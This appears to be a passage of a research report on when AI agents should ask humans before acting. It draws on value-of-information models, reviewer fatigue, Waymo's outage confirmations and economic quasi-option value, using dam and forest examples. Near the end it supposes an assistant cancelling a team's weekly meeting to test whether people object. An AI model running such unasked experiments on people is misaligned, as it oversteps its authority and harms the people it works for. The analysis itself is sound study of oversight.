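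Confidence alone is therefore a poor guide to when an agent should ask. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of language-model agents that ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold. Under the rule it proposes, the model estimates what the user might want and how she might answer each possible question. The model then asks the question with the highest expected benefit minus cost, or acts if no question is worth its cost. In the paper's tests, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the researchers chose the cost per question themselves, and an agent in use would have to estimate it.

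### Delay and attention

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, split the cost into parts. Notifying the human costs κ, the time she spends answering costs η, and each period of delay costs w. She is available in any period with probability a, so on average she takes 1/a periods to answer. For an agent with nothing else to do, this gives

c = κ + η + w/a.

Suppose κ, η and w are all 1. A question costs 4 if the human is available half the time and 12 if she is available one period in ten. Most of the 12 comes from waiting, which a shorter or clearer question would not reduce.

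Delay is especially harmful when a question interrupts a long task. An agent that starts work at midnight and stops ten minutes later to ask something may lose the whole night. The loss is smaller if other parts of the job do not depend on the answer, because the agent can do those while it waits. Wang and colleagues show that having other work can lead an agent to ask sooner. In one example, the agent has a 50% chance of finding the missing information in old records. If it has no other work, it should search the records first. If it has one unit of other work, it should ask at once and do that work while it waits. The chance that the human has to answer then rises from 50% to 75%. How often an agent asks is therefore not a simple measure of how cautious it is.

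Questions also differ in how much attention they need. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) scores each question as one unit of attention, plus up to one unit if it is hard to read and up to one if it was not worth asking. Human annotators comparing conversations with equal numbers of questions agreed with this measure 75% of the time about which took more effort. In customer-service tasks with simulated users, limiting agents to between one and three questions cut the attention score by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the task reward.

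Whether that is a good trade depends on how much reward a user would give up to avoid a unit of effort, which differs between people. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of Dong and colleagues' rule. The agent using it earned slightly less reward than with unlimited asking, and the rule did not reduce the demand on users' attention. This suggests the right formula helps little when the agent estimates the value of its questions badly.

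### When nobody answers

An agent that asks questions also needs a rule for what to do when no one answers. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software assistants that helped a research group arrange its meetings. In an early version, an assistant that had asked whether its user would attend could wait forever for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then let the assistants decide for themselves after five minutes without a reply. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting by mistake. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

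Suppose Alice never errs but fails to reply in time with probability s. If the assistant treats silence as a refusal, asking is worth 40.5(1 − s), which is less than the 40 for booking immediately when s exceeds about 1.2%. A confident assistant is therefore almost as sensitive to missing answers as to wrong ones. If it treats silence as consent, then ignoring the cost of asking, asking is never worse than booking immediately, but Alice can't veto the booking while she is away.

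Scerri and colleagues' solution was to plan a sequence of actions in advance. An assistant might ask its user, wait, postpone the meeting to gain time, and decide for itself only if there was still no reply. They valued each sequence by the expected quality of the decision, whoever makes it, minus the harm from waiting until then. Postponing works because it does little harm and keeps the decision open, but many tasks have no such action.

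### When doing nothing is harmful

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give switching off a value of 0, but this only sets the zero point of the scale, so switching off can still be a bad outcome.

Suppose Alice would have nowhere good to sleep without a booking, and that this is worth −3 to her. She will then accept any room worth more than −3, so the chance that she refuses falls from 10% to 7%. Each refusal also saves her less, 3.5 on average instead of 5. If asking itself loses nothing and her answers are always right, asking gains 0.245 instead of 0.5. The error rate that the assistant will tolerate falls from 1.2% to about 0.6%. If having no room were worth −10 or less, she would never refuse, and asking would gain nothing.

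Waiting for an answer can also do harm that neither acting nor switching off in advance would have done. A car that stops at a junction to ask for help blocks the road even if the answer is yes, as happened during a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its driverless cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask staff for confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the resulting spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some replies and added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

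Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It responded by giving the cars more information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively. In the condition, more information lowers p, while a blocked street and a backlog raise c, and both changes favor acting without asking.

### Why one question affects the others

The cost c varies with the backlog because answering one agent makes the others wait, even if the human never tires. Wang and colleagues consider two stalled agents whose delays cost 4 and 1 per period, with a manager who is available half the time. She should answer the more urgent question first. The other agent then waits two extra periods on average, which costs 2. An agent that counts only its own delay ignores this cost and asks too often.

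With three or more agents, the best order to answer them in can depend on which others are waiting. In another example from Wang and colleagues, the human should answer agent A before agent B if only those two are waiting. If agent C also needs her, she should answer B first, because A will probably find its answer in the records and leave her free for C. So no score that each agent calculates from its own task alone can always produce the right order.

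Frequent questions can also make the answers worse. People who have approved many harmless actions tend to check the next one less carefully, which lowers h. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), reviewers of AI-written code approved more and commented less over time. Some people stop checking altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 80 of 290 incident reports to users who had turned on automatic approval. If someone approves everything, h and f are both zero, so asking has no benefit and the agent still loses c.

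Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates the effect with 125 actions by a coding agent. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 she sees. Each question after that lowers her reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. If the agent asks about everything, 57% of dangerous actions get through. The safest policy asks about 64% of actions and lets 42% of dangerous ones through. Turan assumed this fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so the simulation shows only that asking less can be safer if reviewers tire in this way.

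The condition needs another term to account for fatigue. If one question lowers h by δ for each of n later questions, it adds n × δ × p × L to the expected harm. With δ = 0.02, 30 later questions, and p = 0.1 and L = 5 from the hotel example, the added harm is 0.3, more than half of the 0.5 that the assistant could gain by asking a perfectly reliable Alice. Asking a trivial question early in the day can therefore be a mistake even if she answers it in a second.

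### Asking about steps or about a plan

An agent can ask fewer questions by asking once about a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that do this instead of prompting at each step. But this lowers h for some errors because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later command.

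Suppose an agent has to move a company's records to a new database in 20 steps. Without any checks, the expected loss from errors is 4. Half of that loss comes from deleting the old database, and the rest is spread across the other 19 steps. The human catches 90% of errors when she reviews a step, and each review adds a loss of 0.15. Reviewing the plan adds a loss of 0.5, and she catches only half of the errors. For simplicity, assume she never stops anything good and that reviewing the plan does not change her chance of catching an error later.

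| What the agent asks about | Expected harm prevented | Cost of asking | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| The plan | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Only the deletion | 1.8 | 0.15 | 1.65 |
| The plan and the deletion | 2.9 | 0.65 | 2.25 |

Asking about every step prevents the most harm but has the lowest net benefit, because most steps carry too little risk to justify a question. Asking about the plan and again before the deletion has the highest net benefit, provided the human can catch enough errors by reading the plan. If the human could catch only a tenth of them, reviewing the plan alone would prevent 0.4 of harm, less than the 0.5 lost by asking.

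Wrongly rejecting a plan loses more than wrongly rejecting a single step, because it gives up every good step in the plan. Letting the human edit the plan reduces this loss. But a plan cannot settle everything. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that study participants could not always specify a task completely beforehand, and that small choices the agent made along the way sometimes mattered.

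Which questions belong in the plan also depends on how long their answers stay useful. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from an agent's instructions and supplied it at different points in the run. When the missing information was the goal, supplying it 10% of the way through gave a success rate of 78% on one set of tool-use tasks, where success meant that at least one of three attempts succeeded. The rate was 50% when the agent received the goal 30% of the way through, and 40% when it never received it. By 70% of the way through, supplying the goal no longer helped.

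Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, lost its value more slowly and still helped a little halfway through. At 90% of the run, supplying it gave a success rate of 25%, compared with 33% without it. On coding tasks, however, supplying a missing rule still helped at that point. An agent that is unsure of the goal should still usually ask when it presents its plan, but it can look at the available data before asking about it.

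## When does the risk of an irreversible mistake make waiting worthwhile?

So far, this report has treated delay only as a reason not to ask. But when an act can't be undone, delay also has a benefit, because the agent may learn something while it can still change its mind, possibly without asking anyone. In the 1970s, economists thinking about governments and firms worked out when this benefit is larger than the loss from waiting.

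### A forest that nobody can restore

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who can develop a wild area but cannot restore it. The area's value will become clearer with time, for example if biologists find a medicinal plant there. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied the same problem in parallel, using the example of a highway around Paris that would destroy public forests. They all concluded that a planner who expects to learn more should be slower to develop.

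*Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics* (Dasgupta, 2017) gives a simple two-period version of Arrow and Fisher's model, in which a planner decides whether to develop a forest. Development brings a net benefit of b in the first period. In the second period, it does net harm h if the forest turns out to be precious, which has probability p, and brings a net benefit g if the forest is ordinary. The planner learns which it is at the start of the second period. The planner discounts second-period values by dividing them by 1 + r, where r is the discount rate. On average, development is still worthwhile in the second period, so (1 − p)g is greater than ph.

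The planner can develop now, or wait and develop only if the forest is ordinary:

develop now: b + ((1 − p)g − ph)/(1 + r)

wait: (1 − p)g/(1 + r).

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the planner should develop now only if

b > ph/(1 + r).

The right side is the expected harm from finding out too late that the forest was precious. The benefit g cancels because the planner receives it either way.

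A planner who ignores the chance to learn develops too readily. Development is worthwhile on average in the second period, so this planner expects to develop then anyway and starts now whenever b is positive. A planner who could restore the forest for free would also develop whenever b is positive, but could undo the development later if it proved to be a mistake.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) traces the error to the common practice in cost-benefit analysis of replacing uncertain quantities with their expected values. The mean-reward lemma shows that this is harmless when an agent can learn nothing more. But when the agent can delay a decision until it knows more, this practice leaves out the benefit of waiting.

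### Quasi-option value

The missing benefit is the quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of waiting for someone who expects to learn, minus the value of waiting for someone who does not. Let D be the value of developing in the second period and P the value of preserving the area then, both discounted to the present. Both depend on something the planner does not yet know. First-period values are the same for anyone who waits, so they cancel, leaving

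QOV = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]).

In the first term, the planner learns the truth and then picks the better option, while in the second the planner must pick a single option for all cases. The difference can't be negative, for the same reason that free information can't hurt in Good's theorem.

The formula contains only plain averages, so the effect does not require risk aversion. Waiting helps because the planner can drop the project if the news is bad and go ahead if it is good. Economists also use "option value" for a different quantity that depends on people's attitudes to risk. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that this is the difference between what someone would pay now to secure a good with uncertain benefits and the average benefit they expect from it.

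The formula for quasi-option value also applies if the planner is unsure about which objective is right rather than about the forest. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0, acting is worth U, and there is no discounting. Quasi-option value is then E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0), which equals a robot's incentive to defer to a rational human in the off-switch game. But an agent waiting for news makes the final decision itself, so quasi-option value gives it a reason to keep its options open, but not to let anyone overrule it.

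### A worked example

Suppose a government can flood a valley to build a dam. With probability 0.6, the dam will be worth 10. With probability 0.4, it will be worth −12, because the valley contains something that people would rather have kept. Leaving the valley alone is worth 0. The discount factor is 0.9, so a benefit next year counts for nine tenths of the same benefit now.

Building now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. If the government waits a year and learns nothing, it will still build, which is worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. If it waits and learns the truth, it will build only in the good case, which is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4. The quasi-option value is 5.4 − 1.08 = 4.32. The government should therefore build now if it expects no news and wait if it expects to learn the truth.

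News may not arrive within the year. If the chance that it does is q, waiting is worth 1.08 + 4.32q, which is more than 1.2 when q is above about 3%. The threshold is low because a year's delay without news loses only 0.12. A lower discount factor makes delay more harmful:

| Discount factor | Build now | Wait, no news | Wait, certain news | Quasi-option value | Chance of news needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
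| 0.99 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 5.94 | 4.75 | 0.25% |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.08 | 5.4 | 4.32 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 2.4 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 100% |

The news doesn't have to be very reliable either. If it is wrong with probability e and the government follows it anyway, waiting is worth 5.4 − 9.72e at a discount factor of 0.9. This is more than 1.2 when e is below about 43%. Without discounting, the limit would be 44%, the same as for an agent deferring to a fallible human with these payoffs.

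These thresholds are easy to meet because the dam has a 40% chance of the bad outcome. If the chance were 5%, building now would be worth 8.9 and waiting for certain news would be worth 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 8.55, so the government should build now. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting for certain news is better only if the chance of the bad outcome is above 1/13, or about 8%. Fisher and Hanemann stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that every irreversible act should be delayed. Irreversibility lowers the net benefit of acting, but the planner still has to weigh that benefit against the alternatives.

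### Why only bad news matters

The benefit g dropped out of the forest model, so a planner deciding whether to wait needed to know only how bad the bad case was. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, found the same asymmetry in a model of a firm with one irreversible project, which becomes more expensive to build the longer the firm waits. The firm should invest now only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that news will reveal the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake.

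For the dam, the second quantity is 0.4 × 12 = 4.8. A year's delay loses 0.6, a tenth of the expected gain from the good case. Waiting for certain news is therefore better by 4.8 − 0.6 = 4.2.

Suppose that waiting loses a fixed 0.6, whatever the dam is worth, and that the good outcome rises from 10 to 100. Building now is worth 55.2 and waiting is worth 59.4, so the advantage of waiting is still 4.2. By contrast, an act with a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of being worth −1 should go ahead at once, even though its expected value is only 0.98, because waiting would avoid an expected loss of just 0.01. As Bernanke points out, expected value is a poor guide to whether an irreversible project should start now or wait.

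Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains why good news often cancels out when a firm compares investing now with waiting. If a firm will earn profits in every period once it enters a market, waiting for profits to rise means giving up only the profits it would have earned in the meantime. It collects all the later profits either way. A regulation that limits only very high profits may therefore not affect when a firm invests, even though it makes the investment less valuable.

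The size of the good outcome still affects the decision when the whole benefit arrives at once and delay postpones it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the government should build the dam immediately if the good outcome is worth more than 80, because waiting a year would then lose more than the 4.8 it saves. But the only reason to wait is still that the news might be bad. An agent gains nothing by waiting to find out which of its candidate objectives is right if they all favor the act, even if the act's value varies widely among them.

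This caution doesn't require a fear of losses. Bernanke shows that more uncertainty about bad outcomes makes waiting more attractive even to investors who enjoy risk. He used the model to explain slumps in business investment. In one example, a group of energy exporters forms a cartel that may or may not last, and firms must choose between energy-intensive and energy-saving machines. Investment can collapse while firms wait to see whether the cartel survives, even though both kinds of machine appear better than holding on to the money.

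### Three ways to measure the benefit

Economists measure the benefit of waiting in several ways that are easy to confuse. In a 1994 book on investment, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck treated the chance to invest as a financial option, which its holder can use now or keep. Their option value is the value of being able to invest now or later, with the chance to learn more before deciding, minus the value of having to choose now or never.

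Being able to build the dam now or later is worth 5.4. A government that had to choose now or never would build, which is worth 1.2. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the difference, 4.2, while the quasi-option value is 4.32. Traeger describes quasi-option value as the value of learning for someone who waits, and the Dixit-Pindyck value as the net value of waiting for someone who will learn. The two values differ by 0.12 because that is how much the government would lose by waiting if it learned nothing in the meantime.

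The difference matters more when delay is very harmful. With a discount factor of 0.15, waiting for certain news is worth 0.9 and waiting without news is worth 0.18. The quasi-option value is still 0.72, but the government should build now for 1.2, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero. A positive Dixit-Pindyck value always means that waiting is better, while a positive quasi-option value doesn't settle the question. Traeger's rule for quasi-option value is to act now only if

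NPV > QOV + SOV.

Here NPV is the expected value of acting now instead of never. SOV, the "simple option value", is the value that being able to act later adds when there is no news. For the original dam, NPV is 1.2, QOV is 4.32 and SOV is 1.08, so the government should wait.

A third measure is the ordinary value of information, which is the value of the best plan with learning minus the value of the best plan without it. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, point out that quasi-option value assumes the agent waits with or without learning. Without news, the government would do better to build now, which is worth 1.2, than to wait, which is worth 1.08. The value of information is therefore 5.4 − 1.2 = 4.2, and it is never greater than quasi-option value. It equals the Dixit-Pindyck value here, but the two would differ if waiting were the best choice even without news, for example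 because construction was about to get much cheaper.

An agent that already plans to use what it learns should not add quasi-option value as a separate benefit. In the version with a 5% chance of the bad outcome, waiting for news is worth 8.55, which already includes a quasi-option value of 0.54. Adding 0.54 again would give 9.09, and the government would wrongly wait instead of building, which is worth 8.9. The OECD quotes a textbook by the economist A. Myrick Freeman and colleagues that gives the same warning.

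Quasi-option value is more useful for correcting a planner who ignores learning. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, describes this use as a "shadow tax" on development. With an imaginary tax of 4.32 on building the dam now, a planner who expected no news would value building now at −3.12 and waiting at 1.08, and would correctly decide to wait.

### How large is it in practice?

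Fisher and Hanemann (1989) estimated quasi-option value for a real discovery, using partly hypothetical numbers. A search in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, had found a wild relative of corn that grows back every year and resists several major diseases. Breeders might be able to use it to make corn cheaper, but developing the land could have destroyed it first.

Fisher and Hanemann assume a one-in-four chance that preserving the land will bring any future benefit. The expected future benefit is $0.76 billion from preservation and $3.11 billion from development. A planner who ignored learning would develop the land if development brought even slightly more than preservation in the first period. A planner who expected to learn would develop only if the extra first-period benefit exceeded the quasi-option value, which is about $0.33 billion.

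There are few estimates from real decisions, and they vary widely. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, in which uncertainty about the forests' value justified preserving more of them, but this mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues asked 158 people what they would pay for cleaner water in a lake in Iowa. The implied cost of committing immediately, instead of waiting a year to learn more, was more than 75% of what people would otherwise have paid. That effect is large, but the sample was small and the answers came from a survey, not real payments.

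### What the result requires

The case for waiting depends on five conditions.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the act is hard to undo. If the government could remove the dam and restore the valley for free as soon as bad news arrived, building now would be worth 6, assuming the dam had done no harm by then. Waiting is worth only 5.4, so the government should build now and remove the dam later if necessary. If undoing the mistake cost k, building now would be worth 6 − 0.4k, which is more than waiting is worth if k is below 1.5. Acts that people can partly reverse may therefore not be worth delaying. The OECD notes that a second forest can sometimes grow where people cleared the first, although its ecology will differ.

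The value of waiting also depends on the choice staying open. If a rival takes the site during the year, the government loses the project. In this example, if news is certain to arrive, the government should still wait unless the chance of losing the site is above about 78%. But if news has only a 10% chance of arriving, waiting is worth 1.51, and a 21% chance of losing the site is enough to make building now better.

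The third condition is that people can learn something useful without taking the irreversible step. Fisher and Hanemann think this is common when the uncertainty is about an area's value in its natural state, since biologists can study its plants without anyone developing it. It is less common when the uncertainty is about the benefits of development. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil there is, and this need can strengthen the case for some development now.

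The news must also be able to change the decision. Suppose a survey of the valley will change the estimated chance of the bad outcome from 40% to either 35% or 45%. Building still has a slightly positive expected value at 45%, so the government would build whatever the survey found. The government would learn something from the survey, but the quasi-option value would be zero.

Finally, the agent must take into account, when it plans, that it will use the news. An agent can fail to do this even if it revises its probabilities correctly after every observation. It might average its candidate objectives into a single reward function and choose the best plan for that function as if its beliefs would never change again. For the dam, it would compare 1.2 for building now with 1.08 for building later, and build now. Averaging again after the next observation would not help, because the valley would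 already be under water.

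## When does irreversibility fail to favour waiting?

In the dam example, waiting is better because the flooding is permanent, the site will still be there next year, and the news arrives whether or not anyone builds. If any of these changes, acting first can be better. The table changes one assumption at a time. Otherwise, the dam has a 0.6 chance of being worth 10 and a 0.4 chance of being worth −12, and the discount factor is 0.9.

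| What changes | Build now | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | 5.4 | Wait |
| The government can undo a bad dam at cost k | 6 − 0.4k | 5.4 | Build if k is below 1.5 |
| The site disappears with probability x | 1.2 | 5.4(1 − x) | Build if x is above 78% |
| Only building brings news | 1.2 | 1.08 | Build |
| A trial at one tenth of the scale also brings news | 1.2 | 1.08 | Run the trial, worth 4.98 |

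### Mistakes that people can undo

Being able to undo a mistake makes both waiting and asking less useful. In the simplified hotel example, a booking is equally likely to be worth 60 or −40 to Alice. Booking at once is worth 10 and asking is worth 30, so asking gains 20. If Alice can cancel for a fee of 2, booking at once is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 2 = 29, and asking gains only 1. The assistant will book without asking if the inconvenience of a question exceeds 1, or if her answers mislead it more than about 3% of the time. If she couldn't cancel, it would ask even if her answers misled it up to 40% of the time.

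This does Alice little harm, since an unwanted booking now loses her 2 instead of 40, but only if she notices the booking before the deadline. If she notices it only half the time, booking at once is worth 19.5, and asking gains 10.5 again.

Mistakes about what someone values can be especially hard to notice. If the assistant books the wrong date, the hotel will probably have no record of Alice when she arrives. But if it books a room she considers a waste of money, everything will go as planned and she may never complain. An agent that relies on correcting its mistakes later needs a way to find out about them.

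### Learning that depends on acting

When only building brings news, waiting just delays the same decision. The government builds, and the news arrives too late to use.

The economist A. Myrick Freeman raised this possibility in a 1984 critique of Arrow and Fisher's work. He also argued that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused it with the overall net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. But they accepted his point about learning through development, which they called "dependent learning".

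How much development is best depends on how much is needed to learn something. Freeman assumed that any amount, however small, would reveal everything. A trial that floods a fraction s of the valley is then worth

1.2s + 5.4(1 − s) = 5.4 − 4.2s.

At one tenth of the scale, this is 4.98. A smaller trial would be better still, so in this example the government should build as little as it can. Even the one-tenth trial is better than waiting for news from elsewhere, unless that news is more than about 90% likely to arrive.

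Small trials often reveal less than large ones. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, point out that cutting down a few trees says little about whether a species will die out. In their model, the chance of learning the truth rises in proportion to the amount of development. If flooding a fraction s of the valley reveals the truth with probability s, the trial is worth

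1.2s + (1 − s)(1.08 + 4.32s).

This is highest, at about 2.22, when the government floods 51% of the valley. A one-tenth trial would now be worth only 1.48.

Attanasi and Montesano define the "testing value" as the extra value of being able to learn by developing, on top of any news that arrives anyway. With no other news, the testing value of the dam is 2.22 − 1.2 = 1.02. In this case, the government preserves nearly half of the valley because it wants to learn, when it would otherwise have flooded all of it. *The Value of Endogenous above Exogenous Information in Irreversible Environmental Decisions* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2011) suggests that the chance to learn more by extracting some shale gas could similarly lead to more preservation overall if outside research is already under way.

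The wish to learn has the opposite effect on a government that would otherwise leave the valley alone. If good and bad outcomes are equally likely, the dam has an expected value of −1, so a government that can learn nothing won't build it. If a one-tenth trial reveals the truth, however, the trial is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.95, and the government floods a tenth of the valley. It would run this trial even if it were 88% sure that the dam was a mistake. If the chance of learning is instead proportional to the scale, then at even odds the government does best by flooding 39%.

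An agent uncertain about values can have the same reason to experiment on people. For example, an assistant that is unsure whether a team would miss its weekly meeting could cancel one and see how many people complain. It might do this even if it thought the team would probably object, because the answer would be useful every week afterwards.

Asking is usually a better way to find out than running a trial. In the even-odds version of the dam, waiting a year for a reliable answer is worth 4.5, compared with 3.95 for the one-tenth trial. The trial becomes better if asking reduces the value of waiting by more than 0.55, or if the answer is unreliable enough. The conditions that stop an agent from asking can therefore lead it to experiment.

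Graham-Tomasi notes in a 1993 survey of quasi-option value that people often learn more when they conserve more, which strengthens the case for waiting.

### Choosing how much to commit

Arrow and Fisher's result applies when the choice is all or nothing, or when benefits rise in proportion to the amount developed. In 1980, the economist Larry Epstein studied the case where an agent can choose any amount and benefits are not proportional to it. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher restate his theorem in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002).

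Let x be the amount that the agent commits in the first period, and let b be its beliefs when it chooses again. J(x, b) is the best expected benefit it can then get in the second period. The slope of J with respect to x is the amount that one more unit of commitment adds to this benefit. Epstein's theorem has two parts:

- If the slope is a concave function of b, an agent that expects better information commits the same amount or less.
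- If the slope is a convex function of b, an agent that expects better information commits the same amount or more.

If the slope is neither concave nor convex, the theorem gives no answer.

The proof relies on the fact that an agent's current beliefs are the average of the beliefs it might have after the news. Better information spreads those possible beliefs further apart but leaves their average unchanged. This lowers the average of a concave function of them and raises the average of a convex one. In the concave case, the agent expects an extra unit of commitment to be worth less, so it commits less. Narain and colleagues point out that irreversibility is not part of the theorem's condition.

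The convex case can arise with an ordinary budget. Suppose a town gives its machine 100 euros to spend, some on roads this year and the rest on a beach or a nature reserve next year. The town cares about only one of these two projects, and each is equally likely to be the one. Spending c euros on something the town wants is worth −1/c, so the first few euros matter much more than later ones.

If the machine will learn nothing, it has to split next year's money evenly, and half of it will be wasted. It therefore spends only 41 euros on roads and keeps 59. If it expects to learn which project the town wants, none of next year's money will be wasted, so it can keep less and commit more now, spending 50 euros on roads.

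With a value of √c instead, the machine spends 67 euros on roads if it will learn nothing and 50 if it expects to learn. With ln c, it spends 50 either way. Learning makes each saved euro more useful, which is a reason to save more, but it also means fewer euros are needed. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly returns diminish. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, a later version of Narain and colleagues' work, similarly concludes that the irreversibility effect fails when the "elasticity of intertemporal substitution" is low, meaning that the decision-maker is reluctant to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another.

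Economists disagree about how often irreversibility fails to favour waiting. Graham-Tomasi says that without further restrictions on the model, the irreversibility effect does not hold in general, and quasi-option value, measured as a shadow tax, can be negative. Narain and colleagues think the effect holds widely. They show that some conditions earlier authors considered necessary for it are only sufficient, and argue that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

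The disagreement matters little when an agent is deciding whether to delete a database, because that choice is all or nothing. It matters more when the agent is deciding how much money or land to commit, since expecting to learn what people want could make it commit more or less.

### When waiting is irreversible too

The government can accept a 78% chance of losing the dam site because the dam is so likely to be a mistake. A more confident agent has less reason to take that risk. If the chance of a bad dam is only 10%, building now is worth 7.8 and waiting for conclusive news is worth 8.1. A 4% chance of losing the site is then enough to make building now better.

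Waiting can also allow permanent damage. Suppose an invasive mussel appears in the lake that the town's machine looks after. Treating the lake costs 4, which the town can't get back. There is a 40% chance that the town cares about the native fish, in which case treatment prevents a loss of 12. Otherwise, treatment has no benefit. Treating now has an expected value of 0.4 × 12 − 4 = 0.8.

The machine could instead wait for the town to say whether it cares about the fish. If the town does care, the mussels will have done permanent damage worth d by the time the machine treats the lake. Ignoring discounting, waiting is worth 0.4 × (12 − d − 4) = 3.2 − 0.4d, so the machine should treat the lake now if d is above 6. Above that threshold, the expected damage from treating too late, 0.4d, exceeds the expected waste from treating too soon, 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

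Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analyzes two conflicting irreversibilities in pollution problems such as climate change. A government that expects to learn more has a reason to emit less now, since the damage may be irreversible. But it also has a reason to invest less in pollution control, since it can't recover the money if the controls prove unnecessary.

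Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, added learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical model and found that, for most parameter values, the prospect of better information reduced the best level of current emission cuts. Many economists had expected it to justify larger cuts now, because they assumed that the first reason was stronger. Ulph and Ulph also show that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem cannot settle the question.

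This result shows that expecting to learn more about a danger can be a reason to take fewer precautions now. It doesn't show that small cuts are best, because it compares the best policy with learning to the best policy without it, and either could involve large cuts. It also comes from one model based on estimates from the 1990s.

The same problem arises for an AI agent that guards a company's network and suspects an intruder. Disconnecting the servers would protect customers' data, but the company would permanently lose some orders. If the agent expects to know more in an hour, it has a reason to wait, even though an intruder could copy the data in the meantime. The agent cannot use the rule "avoid irreversible acts" to choose, because both options could do permanent harm.

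### Agents that explore until they break

Reinforcement learning agents learn by trying actions and seeing what rewards they get. Much of the theory assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, ask what happens without this assumption.

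An agent is "asymptotically optimal" in the strong sense if it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it is, in any environment that a computer could simulate. Past mistakes don't count against it, so an agent stuck in a trap still meets the standard if it does the best it can there.

Even so, an agent can meet this standard only by trying everything again and again. Suppose it has tried some sequence of actions 50 times with poor results. It might be in a world where the 51st attempt would bring the maximum reward forever, since such a world would have looked the same until now. An agent that never made that attempt would fail to meet the standard in that world, so it has to try again. The same reasoning applies after any number of failures.

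If one of these sequences has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts, and its chance of survival falls to zero over unlimited time. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the agent will either be destroyed or become "incapacitated", meaning that it permanently loses any real opportunity to destroy itself. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, which he could never rule out because he never tried it.

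The theorem assumes that the agent cannot keep its reward close to the maximum forever, although Cohen and colleagues say that their results cover all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption. More importantly, the theorem applies only to agents guaranteed to succeed in every computable environment. Being uncertain, or maximizing expected value, does not give an agent this guarantee.

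Cohen and colleagues show that an expected-value maximizer may stop exploring. In their example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action has an even chance of never giving a reward. Otherwise, it gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the agent becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent sticks with the safe action.

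An expected-value maximizer therefore experiments only while it expects the results to be worth the harm. How much harm it accepts depends partly on how much it cares about the future. Suppose an experiment has a 5% chance of revealing an improvement worth 1 every year, starting next year. This chance is worth 0.45 to an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and 4.95 to one with a discount factor of 0.99, so the more patient agent would accept 11 times as much immediate harm. If the experiment could do permanent harm, the more patient agent would also give that harm more weight.

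Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more. They prove that, if the agent doesn't look too far ahead, it eventually does at least as well as its mentor and almost never needs to defer.

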